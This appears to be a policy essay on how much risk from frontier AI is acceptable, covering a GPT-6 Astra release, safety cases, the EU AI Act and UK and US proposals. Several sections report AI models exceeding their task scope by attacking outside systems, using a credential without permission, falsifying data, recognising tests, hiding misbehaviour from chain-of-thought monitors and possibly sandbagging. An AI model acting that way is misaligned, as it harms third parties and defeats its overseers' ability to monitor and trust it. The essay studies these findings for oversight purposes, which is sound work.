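OpenAI concedes that any model of this type probably has some jailbreaks that work on many different requests, and it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. That aim is reasonable, but the meaning of "sufficiently minimized" then depends on how much effort is enough, which OpenAI doesn't say. A week of work might deter a casual attacker but not a foreign intelligence service.

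### Does Astra stay within its task?

The other danger is that Astra does something harmful that nobody asked for. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built tests that combined very hard problems with a tempting shortcut: attacking a nearby system outside the task. Sol, at its highest effort setting, mounted a serious attack on that system in 55.4% of the tests, while Astra never did.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff in a simulator and had a monitor flag bad behaviour. The more serious flags cover actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The monitor raised 34 of these flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be roughly 30% to 70%. In one flagged case, Astra used a secret credential without permission.

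The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got less reassuring results. It gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which the internet seemed to be available by accident, to see whether it would attack targets outside the challenge. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out the internet more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1.3%.

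On 28 September, AISI reported that with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). Astra's rate is well above the 12% in the system card, so the test conditions or the counting method probably differed.

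This is awkward for OpenAI, which says Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Some of the gap may reflect skill, since a weaker model could try the same attack and fail, but the victim cares only whether the attack succeeds.

Most of OpenAI's case for release consists of comparisons with Sol, which is a poor benchmark because it attacks the wrong system in more than half of a set of tests, even if the tests are very hard. Risk also depends on severity. If Astra oversteps half as often as Sol, but its greater skill makes each lapse three times as damaging, the risk has gone up by half.

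Absolute rates would help more. The 34 flags come to about 1 in 1,600 tasks, or about 630 in a million similar tasks. OpenAI warns against applying the figure directly to the public, who use the model for different things. Even so, someone could compare this rate with a limit, if there were one.

### Tests that the model can recognise

Language models may behave differently if they detect that they are being tested, much as a careful driver takes even more care after spotting a police car. Testers can sometimes use a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, to tell whether it has detected the test.

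In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found higher rates in its own scenarios, with 41.1% at one effort setting and 50.6% at the highest.

Apollo also saw little bad behaviour from Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo doesn't treat Astra's low rates as substantial evidence either way, because the model so often suspected it was being tested and the testing lasted only three days.

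When OpenAI left out the coding tasks in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This helps, but it only removes the cases where a model wrote down its suspicion that it was being tested.

The same uncertainty means AISI's results could overstate the risk. Astra often considered whether the hacking challenge was a simulation, and it sometimes noticed real inaccuracies. If it attacks other people's systems only when it correctly thinks they are fake, the results are much less alarming. AISI is running more experiments to find out whether it does. It also points out that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then acted outside their permitted scope.

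A more serious weakness of the monitors is that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought, and its reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. OpenAI found this mostly by instructing the model to avoid detection, and hasn't reported that Astra avoids detection in ordinary use.

OpenAI's reason for releasing the model anyway is that Astra behaves better, so the monitors matter less. But the evidence for better behaviour comes partly from a monitor that judged the model's chain of thought. If this monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious lapses but only 45% of Astra's, Sol's 73 flags would represent about 81 real lapses and Astra's 34 about 76, and nearly all of the improvement would disappear. There is no evidence that the gap is anywhere near that large, and many destructive actions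 are obvious without the chain of thought. Still, the decline in monitoring weakens the evidence that Astra behaves better, and OpenAI mostly discusses the two separately.

Tests of dangerous capability have a related problem that tests of aircraft parts don't, because a model can deliberately do badly. OpenAI placed Astra below its Critical level in biology because Astra scored too low on four tests. OpenAI also checked whether it could detect deliberate underperformance, and concluded that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra did badly on purpose only when OpenAI told it to, so the biology scores probably reflect its real ability.

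### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was due out in October, but in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Treat Astra as possibly Critical and pause non-compliant work | OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical capability |
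| 1 September | Designate Astra as Critical | It met the framework's definition |
| 3 September | Release Astra, with advanced cyber work restricted | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Reported 28 September | Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | It didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope |

The last decision is good evidence that OpenAI's process can lead it to decide against a release, which the releases alone could not show. The decision probably also cost the company a lot of money.

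The standard OpenAI applied is much harder to work out. Astra also sometimes went outside its scope, in both OpenAI's coding simulation and AISI's challenges, and OpenAI released it. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse, or it may have been about the same and OpenAI had become stricter after three more weeks of experience. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI hasn't published the rate it would have accepted. If the next model passes, it could therefore be because the model is safer or because OpenAI has become less strict.

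The same people made all these decisions, using more evidence than they published. The Safety Advisory Group saw an internal report on Astra's safeguards with details that could help attackers. Such details are kept private for good reasons, but a regulator could have read the full report, as Britain's nuclear inspectors read the safety case for Sizewell B. AISI, Irregular and Apollo could only test the model and report what they found.

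OpenAI has also changed what the evidence has to cover. On 9 September it revised the system card to say more clearly that an absence of failures in its tests doesn't prove that Astra is reliable elsewhere. On 29 September, a day after the news about GPT-6.1, it added a section on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. In the coding simulation, each model only continued an existing conversation for one turn, so the results are weak evidence about an agent that works all day with nobody watching.

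### Anthropic's "very low" and "low"

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, sums up its judgement in words. In its system cards, it rated the risk as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 (September), and it released both models.

Risk ratings such as "very low" can be useful because they don't imply a precise figure where none exists, and a company that publishes a worse rating for a new product is at least disclosing the change. But the ratings depend on the company's own judgment of its tests and safeguards, and readers will interpret them very differently. One person might take "very low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million. Waymo has the same problem with its driverless taxis, since it tracks every risk above "very low" without publishing what that means.

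Such a rating describes the risk, but it can serve as an acceptance criterion only if somebody decides beforehand which word would stop a release. If Anthropic had accepted nothing above "very low", Opus 5.5 would have failed. Anthropic released it, so either the limit is higher, perhaps "moderate", or there isn't one.

In February 2026, Anthropic also weakened its commitment to stop, rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy to drop a pledge to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

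A reasonable argument for this is that if one careful company stops and its less careful rivals carry on, the world may end up with the same models and worse safeguards. But under this argument, the test is whether a model is safer than what others would build, rather than whether it is safe enough. A model could pass that test and still be far too dangerous. The standard would also fall whenever the competition got closer, even though the danger to the public stayed the same.

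### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The paper groups the criteria under identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it is prepared to accept. That fits what happened with Astra. OpenAI's framework describes dangerous capabilities in some detail and has a clear procedure, but its criterion for release doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

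The scores measure companies' written policies, not their behaviour. A company could write an excellent limit and ignore it, or make careful decisions under a vague policy, as OpenAI may have done when it refused to release GPT-6.1. But a vague policy makes it hard for anyone, including the company's own board, to show that a bad decision broke the rules.

### What a safety case for a frontier model would contain

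A developer making a safety case would have to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gave one of the first general accounts of how this could work. The developer writes the case for one model, an independent reviewer checks it, and then it goes to whoever makes the decision, such as the board or a regulator. Everyone assumes the model is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

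Under a safety framework, a company can show that its model stayed below a certain capability level. In a safety case, it would also have to show why models below that level are safe enough.

Buhl and colleagues sketch an example with four parts:

- Scope. The case covers a model that anyone with a free account can use, with an AI assistant that reports suspected misuse to staff. It allows for a year of expected progress in how people use the model, and for some further training. Beyond that, the developer has to write a new case.
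- Objective. The chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must be below 1 in 10 million a year.
- Argument. Experts identify what a model would need to be able to do to cause such an event, and the developer argues that this model can't do any of it.
- Evidence. This includes test results, reports from outside attackers, the experts' names and methods, and a forecast of how much more the model could do with better tools.

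The sketch is only an illustration, but its limit is very strict. HSE treats the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 people as intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year. The sketch's limit is 2,000 times lower, for an event that kills at least 20 times as many people.

It would be extremely hard to show that a model meets this limit. Suppose the developer is 99% sure that the model lacks the dangerous abilities, and thinks that if it does have them, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 a year. The overall risk is then at least 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000 a year, which is 100 times the limit. To meet the limit, the developer would have to be 99.99% sure, and no test of a language model gives anything close to that confidence.

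Astra couldn't use this argument anyway, because OpenAI has concluded that the model does have dangerous abilities in cybersecurity. For models like this, Buhl and colleagues suggest arguing that the safeguards work, or that the model won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI would need both. Its published evidence could be arranged as follows:

| Claim | Evidence | What is missing |
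|---|---|---|
| Attackers can't get Astra's most dangerous help | Refusal tests, four outside teams, vetted access | How much effort a successful attack takes, and why that is enough |
| Astra seldom goes beyond its task | Coding simulation, shortcut test, AISI's challenges | A limit on the rate, and a reason to expect the same behaviour outside tests |
| Monitors stop serious lapses in time | Tests of monitors that see both reasoning and actions | The share of lapses they miss in real use, and the damage done before they react |
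| The remaining risk is tolerable | The judgement of OpenAI's leadership | A definition of tolerable |

OpenAI has plenty of evidence for the first two claims. The gaps are mostly in the argument, as is usual with safety cases. The third claim is the weakest, since OpenAI says its monitors can miss bad behaviour and harm can happen before they intervene.

### Starting before the model exists

Engineers who write safety cases professionally have criticised how they are used in AI. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out most of the method. In other industries, work on a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. AI researchers mostly start theirs when the model is finished, and argue that it is safe to release because nobody found anything wrong with it.

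Feakins and colleagues compare this with aerospace, where an engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and testing it by firing birds at it is only one step among many. For a frontier model, the earlier decisions might include which data to leave out of training so that the model learns less about weapons, or whether to build a more capable model whose reasoning is harder to read. Astra shows that the second decision matters, because OpenAI discovered how much harder the model was to monitor after training it.

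They also found basic mistakes in published examples. In one, the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests on test results, with no argument for why those results are enough.

Their own case study examines two hazards. The first is that a model could help somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and tests but has other aims. The two hazards need very different evidence. A developer can test a model's knowledge of weapons and have experts judge the answers. But good behaviour in tests is weak evidence against deceptive alignment, because a deceptive model would behave well in them too. For the second hazard, the developer therefore has to rely more on how it trained the model and on limits to the damage the model could do.

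The Hugging Face incident strongly supports their main point. OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test, before any release decision, so a safety case required only for release would have come too late to prevent it. OpenAI's rule that Critical models need safeguards during development partly addresses this problem. In September 2026 the company also called for safety cases before training runs continue.

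That could be a major change, depending on who reviews the cases. A developer that writes a case, approves it itself and proceeds immediately gains very little. Feakins and colleagues report that Greenblatt, an AI researcher, thinks safety cases distort people's thinking and developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. A team asked to explain by a deadline why its model is safe will probably find reasons to say it is. Critics of safety cases in other industries also complain about a lack of hard evidence, although Buhl and colleagues report that most people who use safety cases think they work.

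### Judgement or numbers?

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that attacks by friendly testers and other checks from outside a model give very low confidence. Their warning is especially serious for frontier models, because nearly all of the assurance has to come from such tests.

An example shows how little pre-release testing can prove. Suppose 100 testers each spend a week looking for ways to misuse a model and find none, and then 10 million people get access. If one person in 100,000 has an idea that works, there was about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the testers included such a person, while the public includes about 100 of them. Professional testers are far better at this than the average user, but even testers a hundred times as likely to have such an idea would, as a group, miss the problem about nine times in ten.

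Developers have a decent case for using judgement instead of fixed limits. Models change quickly, and the people who build them know the most about them. Buhl and colleagues warn that very specific promises may be wrong for future models that nobody understands yet. Aviation regulators also gave up on measuring software reliability and rely on good practice.

Test scores can also be less objective than they look. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, a score above 80% indicates High capability. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many of the questions. OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer as a precaution, which raised the score to 90%. OpenAI says setting a threshold is difficult for some of its tests of Critical capability in biology, and it chose those thresholds after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts.

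The comparison with aviation is the weakest part of this case. Aviation's good practice comes from decades of accidents that independent investigators examined in public, and an outside authority decides whether a company followed it. Frontier developers have only a few years of experience, and they decide for themselves whether they followed good practice. They can't avoid relying on judgement when assessing whether a model might help with a biological weapon, but they need it much less for behaviour that testers can count.

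For example, OpenAI could have announced, before it tested GPT-6.1, that it would release the model only if it went out of scope less than once in 1,000 runs of a test that AISI designs and keeps secret. By the 3/p rule, showing this would take about 3,000 clean runs. That number isn't a serious obstacle, since Apollo did 10,000 runs of a single task on Astra during its three days. It would be harder to build a test that a model like Astra doesn't recognise.

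## Laws and bills that try to set the limit for AI

Frontier developers mostly choose their own limits, and several laws and proposals would give part of that choice to somebody else. A complete limit names the harm, how likely that harm may be, what proof is enough, and who decides. HSE's criterion for industrial disasters names the harm (50 or more deaths) and the highest tolerable frequency (1 in 5,000 a year), and it is the operator who has to make the case. The rules for AI leave much more open:

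| Text | Harm | Probability | Proof | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | "Acceptable", without a figure | The provider's own assessment and tests | Mostly the provider |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Large-scale harm from the most capable models | Criteria that the provider sets | Model evaluations and a written justification | The provider, under the European Commission's supervision |
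| Anthropic's draft US bill | Over 50 people killed or severely injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from three causes | No figure, but the danger must be imminent | Evidence that persuades a court | A federal judge |
| Proposals from a committee of British MPs | For ministers to define | For ministers to define | An independently checked assessment before release | Ministers set the limit, and a regulator enforces it |

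### What Article 9 requires

The EU's AI Act puts its main safety duties on "high-risk" systems, which include software that ranks job applicants and AI that serves as a safety part of a machine or medical device. Article 9 makes the provider, usually the company that sells the system, manage its risks for as long as it is on the market. For a hiring tool, the work would look roughly like this:

1. The company lists the known and foreseeable risks of normal use, such as ranking older applicants too low.
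2. It estimates how likely and how serious each one is, including under foreseeable misuse. A busy manager might reject everyone below a certain score without reading their applications.
3. It adds any risks that show up once employers use the tool.
4. It removes or reduces the risks through design as far as is technically feasible, adds controls for the rest, and gives employers information and, where appropriate, training.
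5. It tests the tool against measures and thresholds that it set beforehand.
6. It checks that the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

The check on the whole system matters because small risks add up. Ten hazards that each harm 1 applicant in 1,000 could together harm 1 in 100.

The last step sets a vague limit. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the residual risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", but the wording doesn't specify who judges it. In practice the provider does, because it is responsible for managing risk and, for most high-risk uses outside regulated products, also certifies its own system. National authorities can investigate later and order changes or a withdrawal.

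### Acceptable by what measure?

Article 9 doesn't specify whether an AI tool should be judged against human performance, equal treatment or what could be fixed at reasonable cost, and the choice can change the result. Suppose the hiring tool wrongly rejects 3% of qualified applicants under 50 and 5% of those over 50, while human recruiters wrongly reject 6% of both groups. The tool wrongly rejects fewer applicants in both groups than the recruiters do, but it fails a test of equal treatment because qualified older applicants are two thirds more likely than younger ones to be wrongly rejected. Under a reasonable-cost test, the result depends on whether the company could close that gap for €20,000 or €20 million.

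The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act required "any" residual risk to be acceptable. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, written before the Act passed, calls that approach unworkable. It supports amendments from the European Parliament that would have taken reasonableness, costs and benefits into account, given the people affected more say, and added guidance from regulators.

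The final text moved only part of the way. It refers to the "relevant" residual risk instead of "any", and its fourth paragraph mentions "an appropriate balance" in how providers meet their duties. But the sentence on acceptability doesn't mention reasonableness or cost, and a technically feasible fix can be absurdly expensive. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* ties acceptable risk to proportionality and to the British idea of "as low as reasonably practicable". This is a sensible way to make the duty workable, but no court has confirmed it.

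The European standards bodies have drafted a standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228. Companies had hoped that a technical standard would settle the details, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels" and requires providers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability", according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), the entry for the draft from DIN, the German standards body. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, reports that the draft does include methods for deciding whether a provider's safeguards achieve an acceptable level of risk, and that it explicitly considers the needs of vulnerable people.

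A criterion can be objective and still lax, such as "no more than 20% of qualified applicants wrongly rejected". The international standard for medical devices, ISO 14971, leaves the level to the manufacturer in almost the same words, but for riskier devices an outside body usually examines the manufacturer's choice. Most hiring tools would get no such examination before sale. If the Commission adopts the finished standard, companies that follow it will also be legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers.

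CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18228:2026* (2026) is still a draft and carries a warning not to call it a European Standard yet. The Swedish standards body, SIS (2026), took comments on it until 1 July 2026.

An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 also delayed the duties. It moved the start date for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay gives the standards bodies time to finish, but until the duties apply, providers don't have to show anyone that their residual risk is acceptable under Article 9.

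### The EU code for general-purpose models

General-purpose models come under separate rules. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes one way to meet these requirements. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

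The code requires each provider to write its own acceptance criteria. For every systemic risk it identifies, the provider normally defines measurable tiers of model capability. At least one tier must be above the current model's capability. For cyberattacks, a lower tier might cover models that can exploit known flaws in poorly defended systems, and a higher tier might cover models that can find new flaws in well-defended ones. The provider must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify why a model that passes is safe enough.

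It also has to leave a safety margin. Suppose a company's higher tier starts at a score of 60% on a hacking test, and earlier models gained up to 15 points after release as users found better tools and instructions. A model that scores 50% when tested could pass 60% within months. With a 15-point margin, the company would treat any model scoring over 45% as having reached the tier.

If the provider concludes the risk is unacceptable, it can't go ahead until it has added safeguards and assessed the model again. It sends its framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a provider that breaches its duties up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

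The code is stricter than a company policy that nobody else can enforce. Its most useful part is the requirement to justify the criteria, a step developers usually leave out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that companies' thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable meaning. The code also requires companies to log changes to their frameworks and the reasons for them. Without such a log, the paper warns, outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible update from a weaker promise.

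But a provider can follow the code without ever stating a probability. It can measure whether its model is able to find new flaws in well-defended systems, while the code lets it argue in words about how many serious attacks a year the model might still cause. Two companies could therefore accept very different risks and both comply, if the AI Office finds both arguments good enough.

### Anthropic's draft bill

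The United States has no federal law on the risks of frontier AI. In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic was circulating a draft bill on them among lawmakers, and the company confirmed the report. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the draft would let the government block a model that poses a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.

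The danger has to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control, so a model that gave the same fatal medical advice to 60 people wouldn't qualify.

Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess the companies and their models. If an evaluator found an imminent danger, the department would have to be told within 72 hours. Neither the department nor any other agency could halt a model on its own authority. The department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do it.

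Developers could pay their evaluators directly, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. But an evaluator that wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, deals with this by having Congress's auditors report every year on whether the evaluators remain independent, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

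The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports two criticisms, that the thresholds are high and that the bill's author is a company it would regulate. Anthropic has a lot at stake. In June 2026, the government used export controls to make it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and a rule that only a judge can halt a model might have prevented that. The bill would also replace some state laws, including California's. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that earlier in the autumn Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, had said that AI companies that lobby for new rules while asking for exemptions from competition law could appear to be "moat digging".

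Anthropic argues that the bill would let the government block dangerous models and would make developers test their models, publish the findings, accept independent evaluation and keep their systems secure. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that these were "sensible policies" the company had promoted since June (The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*). A decent argument for involving a judge is that a government that could switch off any model overnight might do so for political reasons.

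Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act (The Standard's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). Three of the FRONTIER Act's four kinds of "critical safety incident" require no harm, including losing control of a model. The July break-in at Hugging Face would probably have counted. It killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so a judge seems unlikely to block a model over it under Anthropic's draft. The LessWrong post complains, however, that even under the FRONTIER Act the government could see a lot but act only on large events.

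### Fifty deaths, with and without a probability

Anthropic's draft and HSE's disaster criterion both use the number 50, but the draft is stricter about severity because it also counts severe injuries. HSE also specifies a frequency. The draft uses only the word "imminent", which describes how soon something may happen and gives little indication of how likely it is.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster of this size. That is five times HSE's limit for an industrial site, but few people would call the disaster imminent. If 20 such models are in use for ten years, the chance of at least one disaster is

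1 − (1 − 0.001)^200 ≈ 18%

If each model were at HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000, the combined risk would be about 4%. A regulator that acts only on an imminent danger could correctly judge that none of the riskier models poses one, and so allow them all.

"Imminent" is also open to interpretation. One judge might require a disaster to be more likely than not, and so leave a model with a 40% chance of causing one on the market, while another might decide that a 5% chance in the next month is enough.

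Who bears the burden of proof makes an even bigger difference. Suppose the evidence on a model is poor, and the yearly chance of a disaster could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50. A chemical plant with evidence like this would stay shut, because its operator would have to show that the risk was tolerable and could not. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay on sale, because the government would have to show that the danger is imminent and this evidence would not be enough.

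A high threshold makes sense for an emergency power, because halting a model that millions of people use is drastic. But the draft has no stricter test for ordinary releases. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks and submit to evaluation, yet they would still choose how much risk to accept.

### "Guardrails for growth"

Britain has no law on frontier models either, and AISI can test a model only if the developer agrees. At a parliamentary hearing on 13 October 2026, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, said that it doesn't certify models and "doesn't say yes or no" to them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). If AISI thought a model was dangerous, it couldn't stop the company from releasing it. Representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI told the MPs that at least some rules should be mandatory. Google DeepMind's representative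 preferred to talk about standards, and Meta's representative praised Britain's existing sector regulators.

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI. The first is that nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. The committee had heard developers promise not to release unsafe models, but the companies use different thresholds, and each one judges whether its own models meet them.

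A House of Commons select committee thinks the government, which answers to Parliament, should decide how much AI risk is tolerable. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Under the bill, the AI Security Institute (AISI) would supply the technical evidence, ministers would set the limits, and a new regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce them. The regulator could pause risky training, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service.

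Developers of designated high-risk systems would need to support their safety claims with evidence before release and give independent evaluators proper access. They would also have to repeat the assessment after a material change in a system's capabilities, protections or use. OpenAI's addition of always-on agents to GPT-6 Astra a few weeks after release would probably count as such a change.

The committee wants extra safeguards for irreversible releases, which are mostly open-weight models that anyone can download and run. If a chatbot running on the developer's own computers turns out to have a flaw, the developer can withdraw it the same day. The developer can't recall a model that people have already copied, so monitoring after release can't make up for weak evidence before it.

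This proposal is the clearest about who decides, but the committee leaves the actual limits to ministers, who could choose words as vague as the companies'. Ministers also want the economic benefits, which the committee puts at up to £400 billion after ten years. Weighing benefits against risks is part of their job, but the benefits side probably has more lobbyists. The committee also points out that most of the leading models come from the United States and China. A British regulator could keep a foreign model off the British market, but it couldn't stop a foreign company from training one.

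Before the report, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, had told the committee only that the government was still considering the full range of interventions (Narayan (2026)). The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, first responded on 30 November, when one of the report's authors questioned him in Parliament (transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham set out four principles: humans stay in control of AI, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

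Burnham wants other countries to agree to these principles at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, and AISI will publish proposed international standards before then, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham: We need to draw a line in the sand*. The second and third principles match the committee's proposals quite well. But none of the four defines how much risk is too much, and Burnham didn't promise the bill. His answer wasn't a formal reply to the report.

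### Proposals for a number

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of limit. Most company frameworks use capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do. A risk threshold directly limits how much risk is acceptable. The paper's example is a rule that a model may add no more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage.

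They consider risk thresholds more principled because people care about harm, not test scores. But risk is much harder to estimate than capability, so they recommend that companies first set a risk threshold, use it to work out capability thresholds, and make most decisions with those capability thresholds.

For example, suppose 50 criminal groups each attempt a huge cyberattack every year, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of doing $1 billion in damage. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is about 1%. The risk threshold could be that a new model may raise this chance by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

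A model that makes each group 10% more likely to succeed would add 0.1 points, so it could go on sale without special safeguards. A model that triples their chances would add about 2 points, or 20 times the limit, so the company could release it only with safeguards that stop at least 95% of the help it gives attackers. The risk threshold therefore determines both the capability threshold, which is a 10% increase in attackers' success, and how effective the safeguards must be above it.

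If the example had 500 such groups instead of 50, the safeguards would have to stop about 99.5% of the help. A 10% increase is also hard to detect. Researchers would need about 1,600 attempts with the model and 1,600 without it to tell a success rate of 55% from one of 50% in an experiment.

*Establishing AI risk thresholds*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), looks at nuclear power, food, drugs and aviation as precedents for AI. It finds that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk after weighing risks against benefits. Developers then have to show that their products meet it. CFG's *AI risk thresholds* calls for countries to agree on thresholds because the effects of advanced AI cross borders.

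### "Not a perfect science"

One objection to a legal limit on catastrophic risk from AI is that nobody can estimate the probabilities. On 5 October 2026, the New York City Council questioned four AI companies under oath. ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo de Nueva York* (2026) reports that Google's representative, Alice Friend, said predicting catastrophic risk was not a perfect science and there was no rigorous enough basis for giving some of these risks precise probabilities. Meta's representative did not want to be imprecise. Anthropic's representative said the company had worked on the problem for four years and publishes how likely it thinks certain threats are, though he called the process intricate.

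The New York City Council's speaker, Julie Menin, concluded that none of the companies could quantify the risk of a cataclysmic event. At the same hearing, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, said humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path (Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’ in NYC hearing* (2026)). When some informed people put the risk above 50% and others can't estimate it, a limit of 1 in 10 million a year seems to make little sense.

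Friend is right about precision, but a regulator can apply a limit without a precise estimate. It can ask for a range, like the one HSE gave for nuclear accidents, and compare the worst plausible value with the limit. If the range is 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the model meets a limit of 1 in 500 but fails a limit of 1 in 5,000.

Aviation shows that a limit can be useful even when tests can't confirm that it has been met. Engineers use its billion-hour target to decide which functions need a backup and the most careful work. A limit for AI could guide similar decisions. Koessler and colleagues propose using one to set capability thresholds and the strength of safeguards.

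A company can't easily avoid judging how much risk is acceptable by refusing to state a limit, because releasing a model means accepting some level of risk. If the company has no idea whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10 or 1 in a million, that uncertainty is a reason to worry about the release and a poor argument against having a limit.

The objection is strongest for dangers with no track record, such as a model that deceives its developers. The estimated probability of that might range from almost zero to almost certain. Every model would then fail any sensible limit, or the company's experts would narrow the range until the model passed. A bad estimate can do real damage here because it looks like a measurement. For these dangers, a regulator would do better to limit behaviour that testers can count and to require containment that doesn't depend on the estimate.

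### Who should choose?

Developers know the most about their models. Fladgate reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues they already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. But a developer earns money from a release, and most of the people who could die in a catastrophe have no say in the company's decision. TechRadar compares leaving this decision to developers with letting drug companies decide privately whether they have tested their medicines enough. OpenAI itself has called for democratically accountable standards to replace the present arrangement.

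At the New York hearing, Menin asked the companies to promise not to release a model that failed an internal test or a test by evaluators they hadn't chosen. OpenAI's representative, Morgan Dwyer, replied that OpenAI wouldn't release models it didn't consider safe. Under that answer, OpenAI still makes the decision, and it could consider a model safe even if the model failed somebody else's test.

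Governments can also choose a bad limit. President Trump has called the safety warnings a hoax, and an administration that believes this might set a very loose limit or none. Voters can at least see a public limit and, unlike with a company's safety committee, vote out the people who set it.

The committee's division of work deals with the point about expertise fairly well. AISI or the developer is best placed to judge how likely a model is to help with a cyberattack, because that is a technical question. An engineer's opinion counts for no more than anyone else's on whether the benefits justify that risk, since that judgment isn't technical.

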